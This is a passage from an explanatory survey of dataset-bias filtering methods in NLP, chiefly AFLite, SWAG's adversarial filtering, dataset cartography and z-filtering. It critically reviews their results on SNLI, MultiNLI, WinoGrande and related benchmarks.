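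The depth of the adversaries should depend on the classifier that will use the vectors. If it is linear, linear adversaries are better, since non-linear ones left 5 to 11 points more for a linear classifier to detect. If it is non-linear, the adversaries should be at least as complex. Stacey and colleagues suspect that non-linear adversaries may be needed in larger numbers, but they did not test this. An ensemble of both kinds is also untested. In either case, the relearning test should use several new classifiers of each kind and examples not used in adversarial training.

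## Removing predictable examples with AFLite

Filtering changes only the training data, whereas loss weights and adversaries change how the main model trains. Researchers can therefore train any model on the filtered data in the ordinary way. The filter uses many simple classifiers instead of a single biased model. If most of them predict an example's label correctly without having trained on that example, the filter deletes it.

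### Replacing wrong answers in SWAG

The idea behind AFLite comes from *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018), a set of 113,000 multiple-choice questions built from pairs of consecutive video captions. Each question gives the first caption and the start of the second, and the system has to pick the real ending out of four. In one, a woman sits down at a piano on stage, and the right ending has her put her fingers on the keys. A language model wrote most of the wrong endings. Machine-written text has its own style, so a classifier might spot the real ending from style alone.

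To prevent this, the researchers generated 1,023 candidate endings for each caption and searched for those that style alone could not give away. They called the search adversarial filtering. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Split the questions at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Train a classifier on the training part to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. In each test question, replace two wrong endings that the classifier ranks below the real one with candidates it finds more plausible.

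The classifier's accuracy fell from about 60% to close to chance. Because the split changes every time, the finished dataset is hard for this kind of classifier no matter how it is split. *HellaSwag* (2019), a follow-up dataset, describes this as the key idea.

Zellers and colleagues deliberately used a shallow classifier, which combined four models based on features such as sentence length, word choice and the order of common words. A stronger classifier might also have learned that some events, such as riding a horse using a hose, are unlikely in any context. The researchers chose to filter only on style, although a broader definition of an artefact could include such unlikely events. A correct prediction by their classifier is therefore good evidence of a stylistic clue.

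### Deleting questions in WinoGrande

SWAG's procedure doesn't work for NLI because each example has only one hypothesis and no pool of spare ones. In *WINOGRANDE*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) introduced a version that deletes whole examples and needs no generated text. They were building a large counterpart to the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of commonsense reasoning. In one of its questions, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, and the system has to decide what "it" refers to. Crowd workers wrote 77,000 questions of this kind, and 53,000 passed a check by other workers.

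The new algorithm was AFLite, short for Lightweight Adversarial Filtering. SWAG's method retrains its classifier at every iteration, which would take a lot of computation with a model like BERT. AFLite runs the large model over the data only once. Sakaguchi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 questions, discarded those questions, and stored RoBERTa's vectors for the other 47,000. They then trained logistic regressions on the vectors and used them to choose which questions to delete, after which 12,282 remained.

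In one question that AFLite deleted, a monkey plays with some balls and ignores some blocks because he finds "them" exciting. "Exciting" is positive and so is playing with something, so matching the two gives the answer, the balls. No single word reveals the answer, so this kind of clue is hard to find by counting words.

To measure the effect, Sakaguchi and colleagues compared the vectors of questions whose answer was option 1 with those whose answer was option 2. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 2.53 before filtering, 2.51 after random deletion, 2.42 after deletion based on word–label associations, and 0.12 after AFLite. The last figure is weaker evidence than it appears because AFLite used those same vectors to choose what to delete.

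### Representation bias and the predictability score

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, gave AFLite a theoretical basis and tested it on NLI. Suppose S is a subset of the dataset D, and T is a random part of S. One trains a simple classifier on the features of the examples in S but not in T, then measures its accuracy on T. The representation bias of S is the average of that accuracy over all choices of T:

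R(S) = E_T [accuracy on T of a classifier trained on S \ T]

The ideal filter, which the paper calls AFOpt, would find the subset of at least n examples with the lowest R(S). This is infeasible because computing R(S) exactly for even one subset means training a classifier for every possible T, and the number of possible T grows exponentially with the size of S. There are also too many subsets to search, since the number of ways to choose 182,000 examples from SNLI's 550,000 has about 150,000 digits.

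The researchers made the problem manageable by regrouping the average. If every T has the same size and is equally likely, averaging over splits and then over the examples in each split gives the same result as averaging over examples and then over the splits that hold each one out. Each example i therefore has its own predictability score, the share of classifiers that predict its label y_i correctly when they have not trained on it:

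p(i) = E_{T containing i} [1 if the classifier trained on S \ T predicts y_i, otherwise 0]

R(S) = (1/|S|) × Σ_{i in S} p(i)

Le Bras and colleagues include the factor 1/|S| in the score, which doesn't affect the ranking. A random sample of splits is enough to estimate every p(i). AFLite then deletes the examples with the highest scores, re-estimates the scores on the remaining examples, and repeats.

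This greedy search may miss the best subset, because an example's score depends on which other examples remain. The researchers considered looking ahead at how each deletion would change the other scores, but that would require retraining without the deleted examples. They also described deleting examples at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores, but left testing this for future work.

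### The algorithm step by step

For SNLI, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa-large on a random 10% of the training data and set that 10% aside. This is the warm-up model.
2. Run the remaining examples through the warm-up model once and store the vector from its last layer before the output. These features never change again.
3. Let S be all the remaining examples.
4. Split S at random m times. Each time, train a linear classifier on t examples and record its predictions for the rest.
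5. For each example, divide the number of correct held-out predictions by the total number of held-out predictions. This is its estimated predictability score.
6. Delete the k examples with the highest scores, skipping any with a score below the threshold τ.
7. Stop if fewer than k examples reached the threshold or if S is down to the target size n. Otherwise, return to step 4.

Le Bras and colleagues list their settings in an appendix. The table adds those for WinoGrande, where Sakaguchi and colleagues used some of the same letters for different quantities:

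| Setting | Synthetic data | SNLI | MultiNLI | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random splits per round, m | 128 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Training examples per classifier, t | 100 | 50,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Most examples deleted per round, k | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 500 |
| Threshold, τ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The SNLI settings are from runs that filtered the data down to 92,000 examples to make a harder benchmark. For the experiments on transfer to other test sets, the researchers fixed n at 182,000, since seeing more of the task helps a model generalise. With the same slice size, filtering 495,000 examples down to 182,000 takes about 32 rounds and 2,000 linear classifiers. This takes little compute because none of the classifiers requires running RoBERTa again.

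The slice size k prevents the filter from deleting too many examples before it updates the scores. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) adapted AFLite to evaluation data and put no limit on deletions per round. In most cases, the first round removed more than half the examples.

### A toy round

Suppose the premise is "A man is playing a guitar on a street corner" and the dataset has six hypotheses, three contradictions and three entailments. The warm-up model gives each hypothesis a single feature, a number that rises the more it resembles a typical contradiction.

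Let t be 3, k be 2, n be 4 and τ be 0.75. The toy example trains a classifier on each of the 20 possible sets of three from its six examples, so each example is held out ten times. Each classifier places its boundary halfway between the average feature values of its training contradictions and its training entailments. If its three training examples share a label, it always predicts that label.

| Hypothesis | Label | Feature | Correct held-out predictions | Score |
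|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is playing music. | contradiction | 9 | 9 of 10 | 0.9 |
| The man is sleeping. | contradiction | 8 | 9 of 10 | 0.9 |
| The man is playing a piano. | contradiction | 5 | 2 of 10 | 0.2 |
| The man is not asleep. | entailment | 6 | 0 of 10 | 0.0 |
| The man has an instrument. | entailment | 2 | 9 of 10 | 0.9 |
| A person is outdoors. | entailment | 1 | 9 of 10 | 0.9 |

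For example, one of the 20 classifiers trains on the contradictions "Nobody is playing music" and "The man is playing a piano" and the entailment "A person is outdoors". The contradictions have an average value of 7 and the entailment has a value of 1, so the boundary is halfway between them, at 4. The classifier labels "The man is sleeping" and "The man has an instrument" correctly, but wrongly labels "The man is not asleep" a contradiction.

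Four examples pass the threshold with equal scores. Since k is 2, the algorithm deletes only two of them, say "Nobody is playing music" and "A person is outdoors". Four examples remain, which is the target size, so it stops.

Before the deletion, 38 of the 60 held-out predictions were correct, a representation bias of 63%. Repeating the calculation on the four remaining examples, with three for training and one held out each time, gives 50%, the same as guessing. Those four include the sentence about the piano and the one with the misleading "not".

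### Why the filter works in rounds

The clue discussed earlier appears in 100 examples, of which 90 are contradictions, 5 are neutral and 5 are entailments. If the filter classifiers can use only this clue to label these examples, they predict contradiction every time, so the contradictions score 1 and the other ten examples score 0. If the slices are small, AFLite removes the contradictions a few at a time until they are about as common as each of the other two labels. The classifiers then stop favouring contradiction and the scores drop below the threshold. About 15 of the 100 examples are left, and the clue no longer predicts the label.

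A filter that made a single pass could delete all 90 contradictions, and the clue would then rule out contradiction. He and colleagues produced this reversed bias when they dropped every example their biased model solved. AFLite can correct the mistake because it filters in repeated rounds. If one slice removes too many contradictions, the next classifiers learn the reversed clue, and the examples that follow it become predictable enough to remove. AFLite can therefore balance a clue across labels, which Gururangan and colleagues preferred to eliminating the clue, but it discards most of the examples that contain the clue in the process.

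Le Bras and colleagues compared AFLite with a version that uses one model and deletes the most predictable examples in a single pass. They used each method to cut SNLI to 92,000 examples. RoBERTa-large scored 72.1% on the single-pass data and 62.6% on AFLite's, compared with 92.6% on the full dataset.

The full algorithm is clearly better at finding examples that RoBERTa can't learn to predict. The comparison changed both the number of models and the number of rounds, so it's less clear why. Lower accuracy also doesn't necessarily mean less bias, since mislabelled or ambiguous examples would lower it too. Hypothesis-only scores on both filtered sets would have helped to show whether the lower accuracy came from less bias or from such examples, but the paper gives none for the single-pass data.

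### A synthetic test

To check that AFLite deletes biased examples, the researchers built a dataset where they knew which examples were biased. The points lay in concentric circles, and each point's label depended on its circle. A straight line can't separate concentric circles, so a linear classifier should fail, while a support vector machine (SVM) with a curved boundary can solve the task. The researchers then gave 75% of the points in each class extra features that revealed the label, and gave the rest random features. With these features, a linear classifier could do well too.

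The table gives average accuracy over ten runs, before and after filtering. Lower separation means that the circles are closer together:

| Separation | Linear, before | Linear, after | SVM, before | SVM, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 83.5% | 50.7% | 97.0% | 90.7% |
| 0.7 | 74.3% | 52.4% | 89.9% | 82.5% |
| 0.6 | 74.3% | 53.1% | 87.6% | 77.8% |
| 0.4 | 75.4% | 53.4% | 83.8% | 70.7% |

After filtering, the linear classifier performs close to chance while the SVM still does well. AFLite can therefore remove a bias when simple classifiers can detect the bias but cannot do the task.

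That condition holds here by design, but probably not for SNLI. The SNLI features come from the last layer of a RoBERTa model already trained on tens of thousands of NLI examples. The model's output layer alone can turn those features into a label, so a linear classifier trained on them can exploit real inference as well as clues. SWAG's shallow classifiers avoided this problem. AFLite lacks that protection in exchange for finding clues that nobody has listed, and it may also delete sound examples that are easy for RoBERTa to classify.

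### Transfer from filtered SNLI

In their main experiment, Le Bras and colleagues tested whether a model trained on the filtered data does better on other test sets. They trained RoBERTa-large on all of SNLI, on the 182,000 examples that AFLite kept, and on 182,000 examples chosen at random. The random subset is a control that separates the effect of AFLite's selection from the effect of having fewer examples.

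They tested the models without further training on HANS, NLI Diagnostics and a set of stress tests. NLI Diagnostics consists of handcrafted examples sorted by the type of knowledge they require. The stress tests cover competence in semantics, distraction by irrelevant material, and noise such as typos. The table gives means and standard deviations over five random seeds:

| Test | All 550,000 | Random 182,000 | AFLite 182,000 |
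|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | 88.4% ± 2.2 | 56.6% ± 14.7 | 94.1% ± 3.5 |
| HANS, subsequence | 28.2% ± 3.4 | 19.6% ± 5.6 | 46.3% ± 6.0 |
| HANS, constituent | 21.7% ± 7.1 | 13.8% ± 2.9 | 38.5% ± 15.2 |
| Diagnostics, knowledge | 51.8% ± 1.6 | 56.4% ± 0.8 | 53.9% ± 1.6 |
| Diagnostics, logic | 57.8% ± 1.7 | 53.9% ± 1.5 | 58.7% ± 1.2 |
| Diagnostics, predicate–argument structure | 72.6% ± 1.3 | 71.2% ± 1.1 | 69.9% ± 0.9 |
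| Diagnostics, lexical semantics | 65.7% ± 1.9 | 65.6% ± 1.7 | 66.5% ± 1.7 |
| Stress, competence | 77.9% ± 2.5 | 68.4% ± 3.0 | 79.1% ± 1.0 |
| Stress, distraction | 73.5% ± 2.9 | 73.0% ± 3.0 | 72.0% ± 1.8 |
| Stress, noise | 79.8% ± 0.8 | 78.6% ± 0.4 | 79.5% ± 0.4 |

On HANS, training on the filtered data raised accuracy by 6 to 18 points over the full dataset. Choosing examples with AFLite gave much larger gains over the random subset, at 25 to 38 points, because training on fewer examples lowered accuracy by itself. The size of the gain is uncertain for the constituent items, where the standard deviation was 15 points.

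Across the other seven rows, filtering changed accuracy by less than 0.1 point on average compared with the full dataset, raising it in four rows and lowering it in three. Le Bras and colleagues say that their filtered data match or beat the full dataset everywhere, allowing for standard deviation. This isn't quite true of predicate–argument structure, where accuracy fell by 2.7 points, more than the two standard deviations combined.

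Judging by these rows, AFLite discarded two-thirds of SNLI with little loss in performance. Training on the random subset lowered scores on the competence tests by almost 10 points, and training on the filtered data avoided that drop. But the random subset gave the best score on the knowledge items, which is hard to explain and suggests that differences of a few points on NLI Diagnostics mean little.

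### The missing half of HANS

The HANS figures in the table cover only pairs where the premise does not entail the hypothesis. A model that never predicted entailment would score 100% on all three types. Some of the gain may therefore come with lower accuracy on the entailed pairs, as it did with Clark and colleagues' product of experts.

There is reason to suspect such a shift here, because Le Bras and colleagues mention that the filtered SNLI contains many more neutral examples than contradictions. A model trained on it may well predict neutral more often, and since HANS merges neutral with contradiction, every neutral prediction on a non-entailed pair counts as correct. The random subset does not control for this, because its labels should be about as balanced as those of the full dataset. A random subset with the same label proportions as the filtered data would have been a better control.

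The result for predicate–argument structure also suggests that the model did not learn to attend to sentence structure. Those items test whether a model can identify who does what to whom, as do many HANS pairs, such as the one about the doctor who paid the actor. Attending to sentence structure should have improved performance on both tests, but the model improved only on the non-entailed half of HANS. This evidence is weak because the two tests differ in many other ways.

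Accuracy on the non-entailed pairs in HANS, averaged over the three types, rose from 46.1% to 59.6%. HANS has equal numbers of entailed and non-entailed pairs, so overall accuracy improved only if the model lost fewer than 13.5 points on the entailed pairs. That may have happened, but without accuracy on the entailed pairs, the HANS result doesn't show how much of the gain came from better inference.

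### Adversarial NLI after further training

The fourth test set was Adversarial NLI, which people wrote to defeat strong models in three rounds of increasing difficulty. Here the researchers did train further. They took a RoBERTa-large model already trained on SNLI, fine-tuned it on the training data from one round, and tested it on the same round:

| First trained on | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
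|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 58.5% | 48.3% | 50.1% |
| Filtered SNLI | 65.1% | 49.1% | 52.8% |

The filtered data gave a better starting point in every round, with a gain of 6.6 points in the first. But the researchers didn't repeat these runs with different seeds, and gains of 0.8 and 2.7 points could easily be due to chance.

This comparison also has no size-matched control. The filtered dataset is a third the size of the full one, and each model was trained for three epochs, so the model trained on filtered data had received only a third as many updates before training on the new data. That alone might have made it adapt more easily. A comparison with a model first trained on 182,000 random examples would have tested whether the filtering mattered.

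HANS, NLI Diagnostics, the stress tests and Adversarial NLI were all designed to expose weaknesses in models. None is an independently collected dataset in the sense used here, so the experiment did not test whether filtering SNLI helps on ordinary NLI data from another source.

### When deletion leaves too little data

WinoGrande offers another size-matched comparison. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, trained RoBERTa-large on a third of WinoGrande's unfiltered training data, chosen in different ways, and tested it on WinoGrande's own validation set and on the original Winograd Schema Challenge. They ran each version with three seeds:

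| Training data | WinoGrande | Winograd Schema Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 79.7% ± 0.2 | 86.0% ± 0.1 |
| A random third | 73.3% ± 1.3 | 85.6% ± 0.4 |
| The third AFLite selected | 76.8% ± 0.8 | 86.6% ± 0.6 |

On the outside test, the original Winograd Schema Challenge, a model trained on the third of the data selected by AFLite scored one point higher than one trained on a random third and 0.6 points higher than one trained on the full data. The test has only 273 problems, so one point is about three of them. Swayamdipta and colleagues' own selection method reached 87.6%. After their method beat AFLite here, they left AFLite out of their experiments on SNLI and MultiNLI, where a direct comparison would have been more useful for NLI.

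More aggressive filtering can make a dataset unusable for training. Sakaguchi and colleagues mention in a footnote that BERT and RoBERTa did no better than chance when trained only on the 9,248 training questions that AFLite kept. RoBERTa scored 74.7% on the same test set when trained on 10,234 questions, a random quarter of the unfiltered training data.

The selection experiments suggest that AFLite may have removed the easy questions RoBERTa needed to start learning. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large failed to learn at all when they trained it on less than a quarter of the data and chose the examples it was least consistent about. Training worked again once they replaced some of those examples with easy ones. The 9,248 questions that survived AFLite are also less than a quarter of WinoGrande's full training set, at about 23%.

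SNLI is large enough to lose two-thirds of its examples without such a collapse, and RoBERTa had already learned a great deal about language from pretraining. In their image experiment, Le Bras and colleagues instead trained an image classifier, EfficientNet-B7, from scratch on 40% of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult images, it scored 8.5% after training on a random 40% and 10.4% after training on the 40% AFLite selected. It scored 20.6% after training on all the data, so discarding 60% of the images lowered accuracy far more than AFLite's selection raised it.

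## What filtering removes besides bias

AFLite's predictability score measures how easily simple classifiers can predict an example's label, but not why they can, so the filter can delete sound examples along with biased ones. A low score may come from either a misleading clue, like the "not" in the toy round, or a wrong label. If an annotator had mistakenly marked "The man is sleeping" as an entailment, the example would have scored about zero and AFLite would have kept it.

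Le Bras and colleagues list some SNLI examples that AFLite removed and some that it kept. One removed pair has the premise "A man in a green apron smiles behind a food stand" and the hypothesis "A man smiles". Word overlap makes the pair easy, but the inference is also sound, and any NLI model should make it. One kept pair has the premise "An older gentleman speaking at a podium" and the hypothesis "A man giving a speech". Its SNLI label is neutral, though many readers would call the pair an entailment.

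### Filtered SNLI and MultiNLI as benchmarks

Le Bras and colleagues also proposed their filtered datasets as harder benchmarks. They filtered SNLI with features from three different models, the recurrent model ESIM, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, and then trained and tested several models on each filtered version:

| | Full SNLI | Random 92,000 | ESIM filter | BERT filter | RoBERTa filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
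| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 87.6% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 53.6% | 49.5% | 48.5% |
| Word–label associations only | 54.5% | 52.0% | 41.1% | 41.5% | 41.9% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 82.3% | 80.3% | 77.8% |
| Training examples | 550,000 | 92,000 | 138,000 | 109,000 | 92,000 |

On the strictest filtered version, RoBERTa loses 30 points, and the smaller training set explains only about four of them. On MultiNLI, filtering lowers its accuracy from over 90% to 66.2%. Le Bras and colleagues conclude that ordinary benchmarks overestimate what models can do. They also note that RoBERTa loses more when it is given both sentences than when it is given only the hypothesis, and suggest that AFLite removes other biases besides hypothesis-only clues.

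The table may also indicate that filtering removed sound examples along with biased ones. The ESIM filter produced more than three-quarters of the drop in hypothesis-only accuracy. Switching to the RoBERTa filter lowered hypothesis-only accuracy by another 5 points and didn't lower the word-association score, yet RoBERTa's accuracy with both sentences fell by another 16 points. The stronger filter may have removed biases that involve both sentences, such as word overlap, and it may also have removed sound examples that RoBERTa had learned to solve. Le Bras and colleagues accept that AFLite can remove genuinely easy examples, and suggest that future filters take human accuracy into account.

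The human figures come from SNLI's five existing labels for each development example, so they measure how often the original annotators agreed. Under the strictest filtering, disagreement nearly doubled, from 12% to 22%. The same labels also determine the correct answers, which gives the annotators an advantage no model has. The 15-point gap therefore probably overstates how far RoBERTa lags behind people.

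### Informative examples and mislabelled ones

Swayamdipta and colleagues developed dataset cartography to distinguish between kinds of difficult examples. They train a model on the whole dataset and record the probability it gives to each example's label after every epoch. If p_e(y) is that probability after epoch e, and there are E epochs, then

confidence = (1/E) × Σ_e p_e(y)

variability = √[(1/E) × Σ_e (p_e(y) − confidence)²]

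Three made-up examples, each followed over six epochs, show how the measures work:

| Probability of the given label after each epoch | Confidence | Variability | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.03 | Easy to learn |
| 0.20, 0.80, 0.30, 0.90, 0.40, 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.29 | Ambiguous |
| 0.05, 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 | Hard to learn |

"Ambiguous" refers to the model's uncertainty, although some of these examples are ambiguous to people as well. Most of SNLI is easy to learn. The hard-to-learn region includes obvious labeling errors. In one example, the premise describes photographers taking pictures of a girl, the hypothesis describes a photographer taking a picture of a boy, and the label is entailment.

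To test whether low confidence indicates a wrong label, the researchers flipped the labels of 1% of WinoGrande's training examples, choosing ones that had been easy to learn. After retraining, a classifier using only confidence perfectly separated flipped from unflipped examples in a balanced test. The same classifier flagged about 15,000 of SNLI's original labels as wrong. Two of the researchers relabelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged examples without seeing the original labels. They judged 76% of the flagged examples to be mislabelled or too ambiguous to label, compared with 4% of the unflagged ones.

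These figures allow a rough estimate of AFLite's effect on label quality. About 11,000 of the flagged examples would be faulty, or 2% of SNLI. If AFLite kept all of them except the tenth it sets aside for the warm-up model, they would make up about 11% of the strictest filtered version. The true share could be higher because 4% of the unflagged examples, or about 20,000 more, may also be faulty, but the 4% comes from only two faulty examples in a sample of 50.

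Swayamdipta and colleagues also trained RoBERTa-large on a third of each NLI dataset, selected in different ways. The table gives the best of three runs. Each pair of columns shows accuracy on data from the same collection effort and on NLI Diagnostics:

| Training data | SNLI test | Diagnostics, after SNLI | MultiNLI, mismatched | Diagnostics, after MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 92.0% | 61.8% | 90.1% | 65.0% |
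| Random third | 91.3% | 60.4% | 89.2% | 64.6% |
| Hard-to-learn third | 91.8% | 62.0% | 89.7% | 65.3% |
| Ambiguous third | 92.2% | 63.5% | 89.3% | 66.9% |

Training on the ambiguous examples gave the best results on NLI Diagnostics, though the gain over the full data was under 2 points, or about 20 of the 1,105 test examples. The hard-to-learn third also did slightly better than a random third. Even if it contained all 15,000 flagged examples, they would make up only 8% of it. Many hard-to-learn examples are probably correct and informative, so deleting the whole region would throw away useful data.

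Confidence also correlated with agreement between SNLI's annotators. Once confidence was known, variability added little information about agreement. A filter could therefore flag examples with very low confidence for people to check, which AFLite doesn't do.

### Comparing models on filtered test sets

Mislabelled examples do more damage in a test set, where they count against a model that gives the right answer. Phang and colleagues studied this with 18 pretrained models, using each one both as a filter and as a model under test. They filtered only the validation data and trained the tested models on full training sets, so smaller training sets can't explain the results. The table shows how often annotators agreed on the examples that survived:

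| Filter model | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 88.1% | 88.5% |
| MiniBERTa, pretrained on a million words | 85.8% | 87.2% |
| BERT-base | 79.2% | 81.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | 75.0% | 75.4% |
| DeBERTa v3 large | 73.2% | 73.2% |

Stronger filters leave a larger share of examples on which annotators disagree. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They recommend collecting more labels for them and testing whether a model predicts the spread of human answers, because accuracy against a single majority label makes little sense when people disagree.

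Filtering also made model rankings unreliable. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on MultiNLI, but none scored above 45% after filtering with DeBERTa v3 large. With strong filters, nearly all scores on both NLI datasets were between 35% and 45%, so a small number of examples could change the order. Filtering also distorted the rankings systematically when the filter and the tested model started from the same pretrained model. The tested model then usually dropped several places, and it never rose. Only the weakest models did not drop, because they were already at the bottom.

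The benchmark results of Le Bras and colleagues show a similar effect. RoBERTa beats BERT by 1.3 points on the full SNLI data, 9.6 points on the version filtered with BERT, and 5.6 points on the version filtered with RoBERTa. RoBERTa's measured advantage on a filtered version therefore depends heavily on the filter.

Data that people write to fool a particular model can have the same problem. Phang and colleagues trained their models on SNLI and MultiNLI and tested them on Adversarial NLI. In the second and third rounds, where the writers were trying to fool RoBERTa-large, most models scored at chance, the largest DeBERTa models scored above it, and RoBERTa-large scored clearly below it. This is weaker evidence than the filtering experiments because only two of the 18 models had served as adversaries. Phang and colleagues advise testing many models and not using the adversary's own score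 to measure a dataset's difficulty. Filtering with several models might spread the disadvantage more fairly, but it would still favour disputed examples.

A filtered benchmark may not stay difficult for long either. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) describes an arms race in which researchers filter a dataset against current models and larger models solve it within a year or two. The best accuracy rose from 59% to 86% on SWAG, from 47% to 93% on HellaSwag and from 79% to 90% on WinoGrande. Phang and colleagues tested models with at most 1.5 billion parameters and did not include generative models such as GPT-3, so it is uncertain how strongly filtering would distort comparisons between today's large language models.

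### Is every correlation with a word spurious?

The case for filtering depends on which correlations count as bias. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest position in *Competency Problems*, where they argue that in a test of language understanding, no single word should make any label more likely than another. "Amazing" usually indicates a positive film review, but a competent reader knows that negation or sarcasm can reverse its meaning.

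In their model of how bias arises, a word is equally common with two labels, but annotators discard a fraction r of the examples where it appears with the second label. Of every 100 examples containing the word, 50 with the first label remain and 50 × (1 − r) with the second. The probability of the first label given the word is then 1 / (2 − r), or 67% if r is one half. Collecting more data in the same way makes the bias easier to detect but doesn't lower this probability.

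To detect it, Gardner and colleagues compute a z-statistic for each word and label:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √[p₀ × (1 − p₀) / n]

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with the label, and p₀ is one third for SNLI. If 40% of a word's occurrences are in contradictions, z is 1.4 for a word that occurs 100 times and 14 for one that occurs 10,000 times. With their correction for testing 28,000 words, the significance threshold for z is about 5. The test therefore finds weak biases in common words that a ranking by strength of association misses, such as "for" and "to" with neutral and "there" with entailment.

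These weak biases seem to affect models. When Gardner and colleagues gave single words to an SNLI-trained model, its average probability of entailment was 14.7 points higher for the 50 words most strongly tied to entailment than for the 50 least tied to it. The differences were 7.9 points for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. However, single-word inputs are very unnatural, so the effect may differ in full sentences.

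Gardner and colleagues are uneasy about deleting whole examples because of one feature, since a filter could remove a word such as "nobody" from SNLI almost entirely. But they found far fewer word–label correlations in the ambiguous examples from dataset cartography than in a random sample of the same size, so selecting examples by how a model learns them can reduce word bias without a list of suspect words.

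Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that this reasoning becomes impractical when extended to longer phrases. If every word is suspect because context can change its effect, then so is every pair of words. Suppose a sentiment dataset contains "very good" and "not bad" as positive examples and "very bad" and "not good" as negative ones. Each word appears equally often with both labels, but a model can memorise the pairs and then label "not very good" positive. Balancing the pairs would leave the same problem with longer phrases, and if every combination were balanced, up to the length of the longest text, the model would have nothing to learn.

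Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that some correlations are worth keeping. Readers assume that people are happy to receive a gift and that an elephant is taller than a zebra, unless the text suggests otherwise. A model could not learn these assumptions from a dataset in which they held no more often than chance. Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather add examples with negation, sarcasm and other informative contexts, let models abstain when a text leaves the answer open, and rely less on training with large labelled datasets.

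This objection is stronger against AFLite than against balancing single words in NLI. If "happy" appears equally often with all three labels, a model can still learn that a premise about receiving a gift makes a hypothesis about happiness more likely. AFLite's features come from both sentences, so it may delete the examples from which a model would learn this connection. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and improve generalisation, but they argue against trying to remove all of them. Their argument doesn't show that moderate filtering does more harm than good.

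Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, question whether the main model learns the bias from examples that a biased model solves. They took the MultiNLI validation examples that both an ordinary BERT and a biased model answered correctly. For each model, they removed one word or word piece at a time and measured how much the score of the correct label changed. If the two models' patterns of change differed enough, they counted the models as relying on different evidence. They set the cutoff using examples that two people had judged by hand.

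BERT relied on different evidence from the biased model in 32.0% of these examples when the biased model was a hypothesis-only classifier, and in 32.4% when it was TinyBERT. In one contradiction, the hypothesis-only classifier relied mostly on "never", while BERT also used "worked" in the premise and "never worked" in the hypothesis. The comparison with the hypothesis-only classifier covered only the words of the hypothesis, so a model that carefully compared "never" with the premise could look similar to one that ignored the premise. The 32.0% figure may therefore be too low.

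Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that down-weighting all these examples wastes training data. Their experiment does not fully support this conclusion, because they did not retrain a model with the examples restored to full weight. They also caution that a main model using different words may just be using a different bias. Their finding still weakens the case for deleting an example solely because a biased model can solve it.

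### Filtering by named features and generating new examples

In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022), Wu, Gardner and colleagues tried to avoid AFLite's problem by filtering on named features and replacing the deleted data. They trained GPT-2 to write new premises, labels and hypotheses, penalising it for giving high probability to a hypothesis under the wrong label. They then used a RoBERTa-large model trained on the original data to discard examples whose labels it predicted with low confidence.

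Z-filtering builds a dataset in batches. Before each batch, it computes z-statistics for the examples accepted so far, then rejects any new example that has one of the features most strongly associated with its label. The features are single words and word pairs, hypothesis length, word overlap and the predictions of a hypothesis-only BERT. If "nobody" is strongly associated with contradiction, the filter can still accept an entailed hypothesis containing the word, because it checks each feature against the example's own label.

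GPT-2 picked up SNLI's biases so thoroughly that z-filtering would have rejected about 85% of its examples. The researchers therefore trained it further to avoid biased features. They tested three ways of combining old and new data, using BERT-base trained in the ordinary way on each version:

| Training data | Examples | SNLI | SNLI-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SNLI | 549,367 | 90.5% | 80.3% ± 0.5 |
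| All of SNLI plus filtered new examples | 1,142,475 | 90.7% | 81.8% ± 0.5 |
| SNLI and new examples, filtered separately | 933,085 | 88.1% | 82.8% ± 0.4 |
| Filtered SNLI, then new examples filtered against it | 927,906 | 88.1% | 82.8% ± 0.2 |

Adding new examples while keeping all the old ones raised accuracy on SNLI-hard by 1.4 points and did not lower it on the full test set. Filtering the original data as well added another point on SNLI-hard but lowered accuracy on the full set by about 2.6 points. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' product of experts had already come within a point of that SNLI-hard result with little loss of accuracy on the full set, so filtering has no clear advantage on these two tests. It did help on other tests, where Wu and colleagues report gains of up to 13.3 points for syntactic bias and up to 4.2 points on average across a set of adversarial tests. Combining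 their data with a product of experts further improved results on hard subsets.

Their method also treats easy examples differently from AFLite, because it can keep those that are sound. The RoBERTa check keeps new examples that are easy for a strong model to label, which helps to exclude mistakes, and z-filtering rejects only examples with a listed biased feature. However, RoBERTa also learned from the biased data, so it may be most confident about new examples that share the old biases, and z-filtering misses any bias that isn't on its list.

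## Selecting hard examples when only the data can be changed

When someone fine-tunes a closed language model through a company's interface, they upload examples, the company runs its own training procedure, and they can then query the finished model. They can't change the loss or attach an adversary, so they can only choose the training examples.

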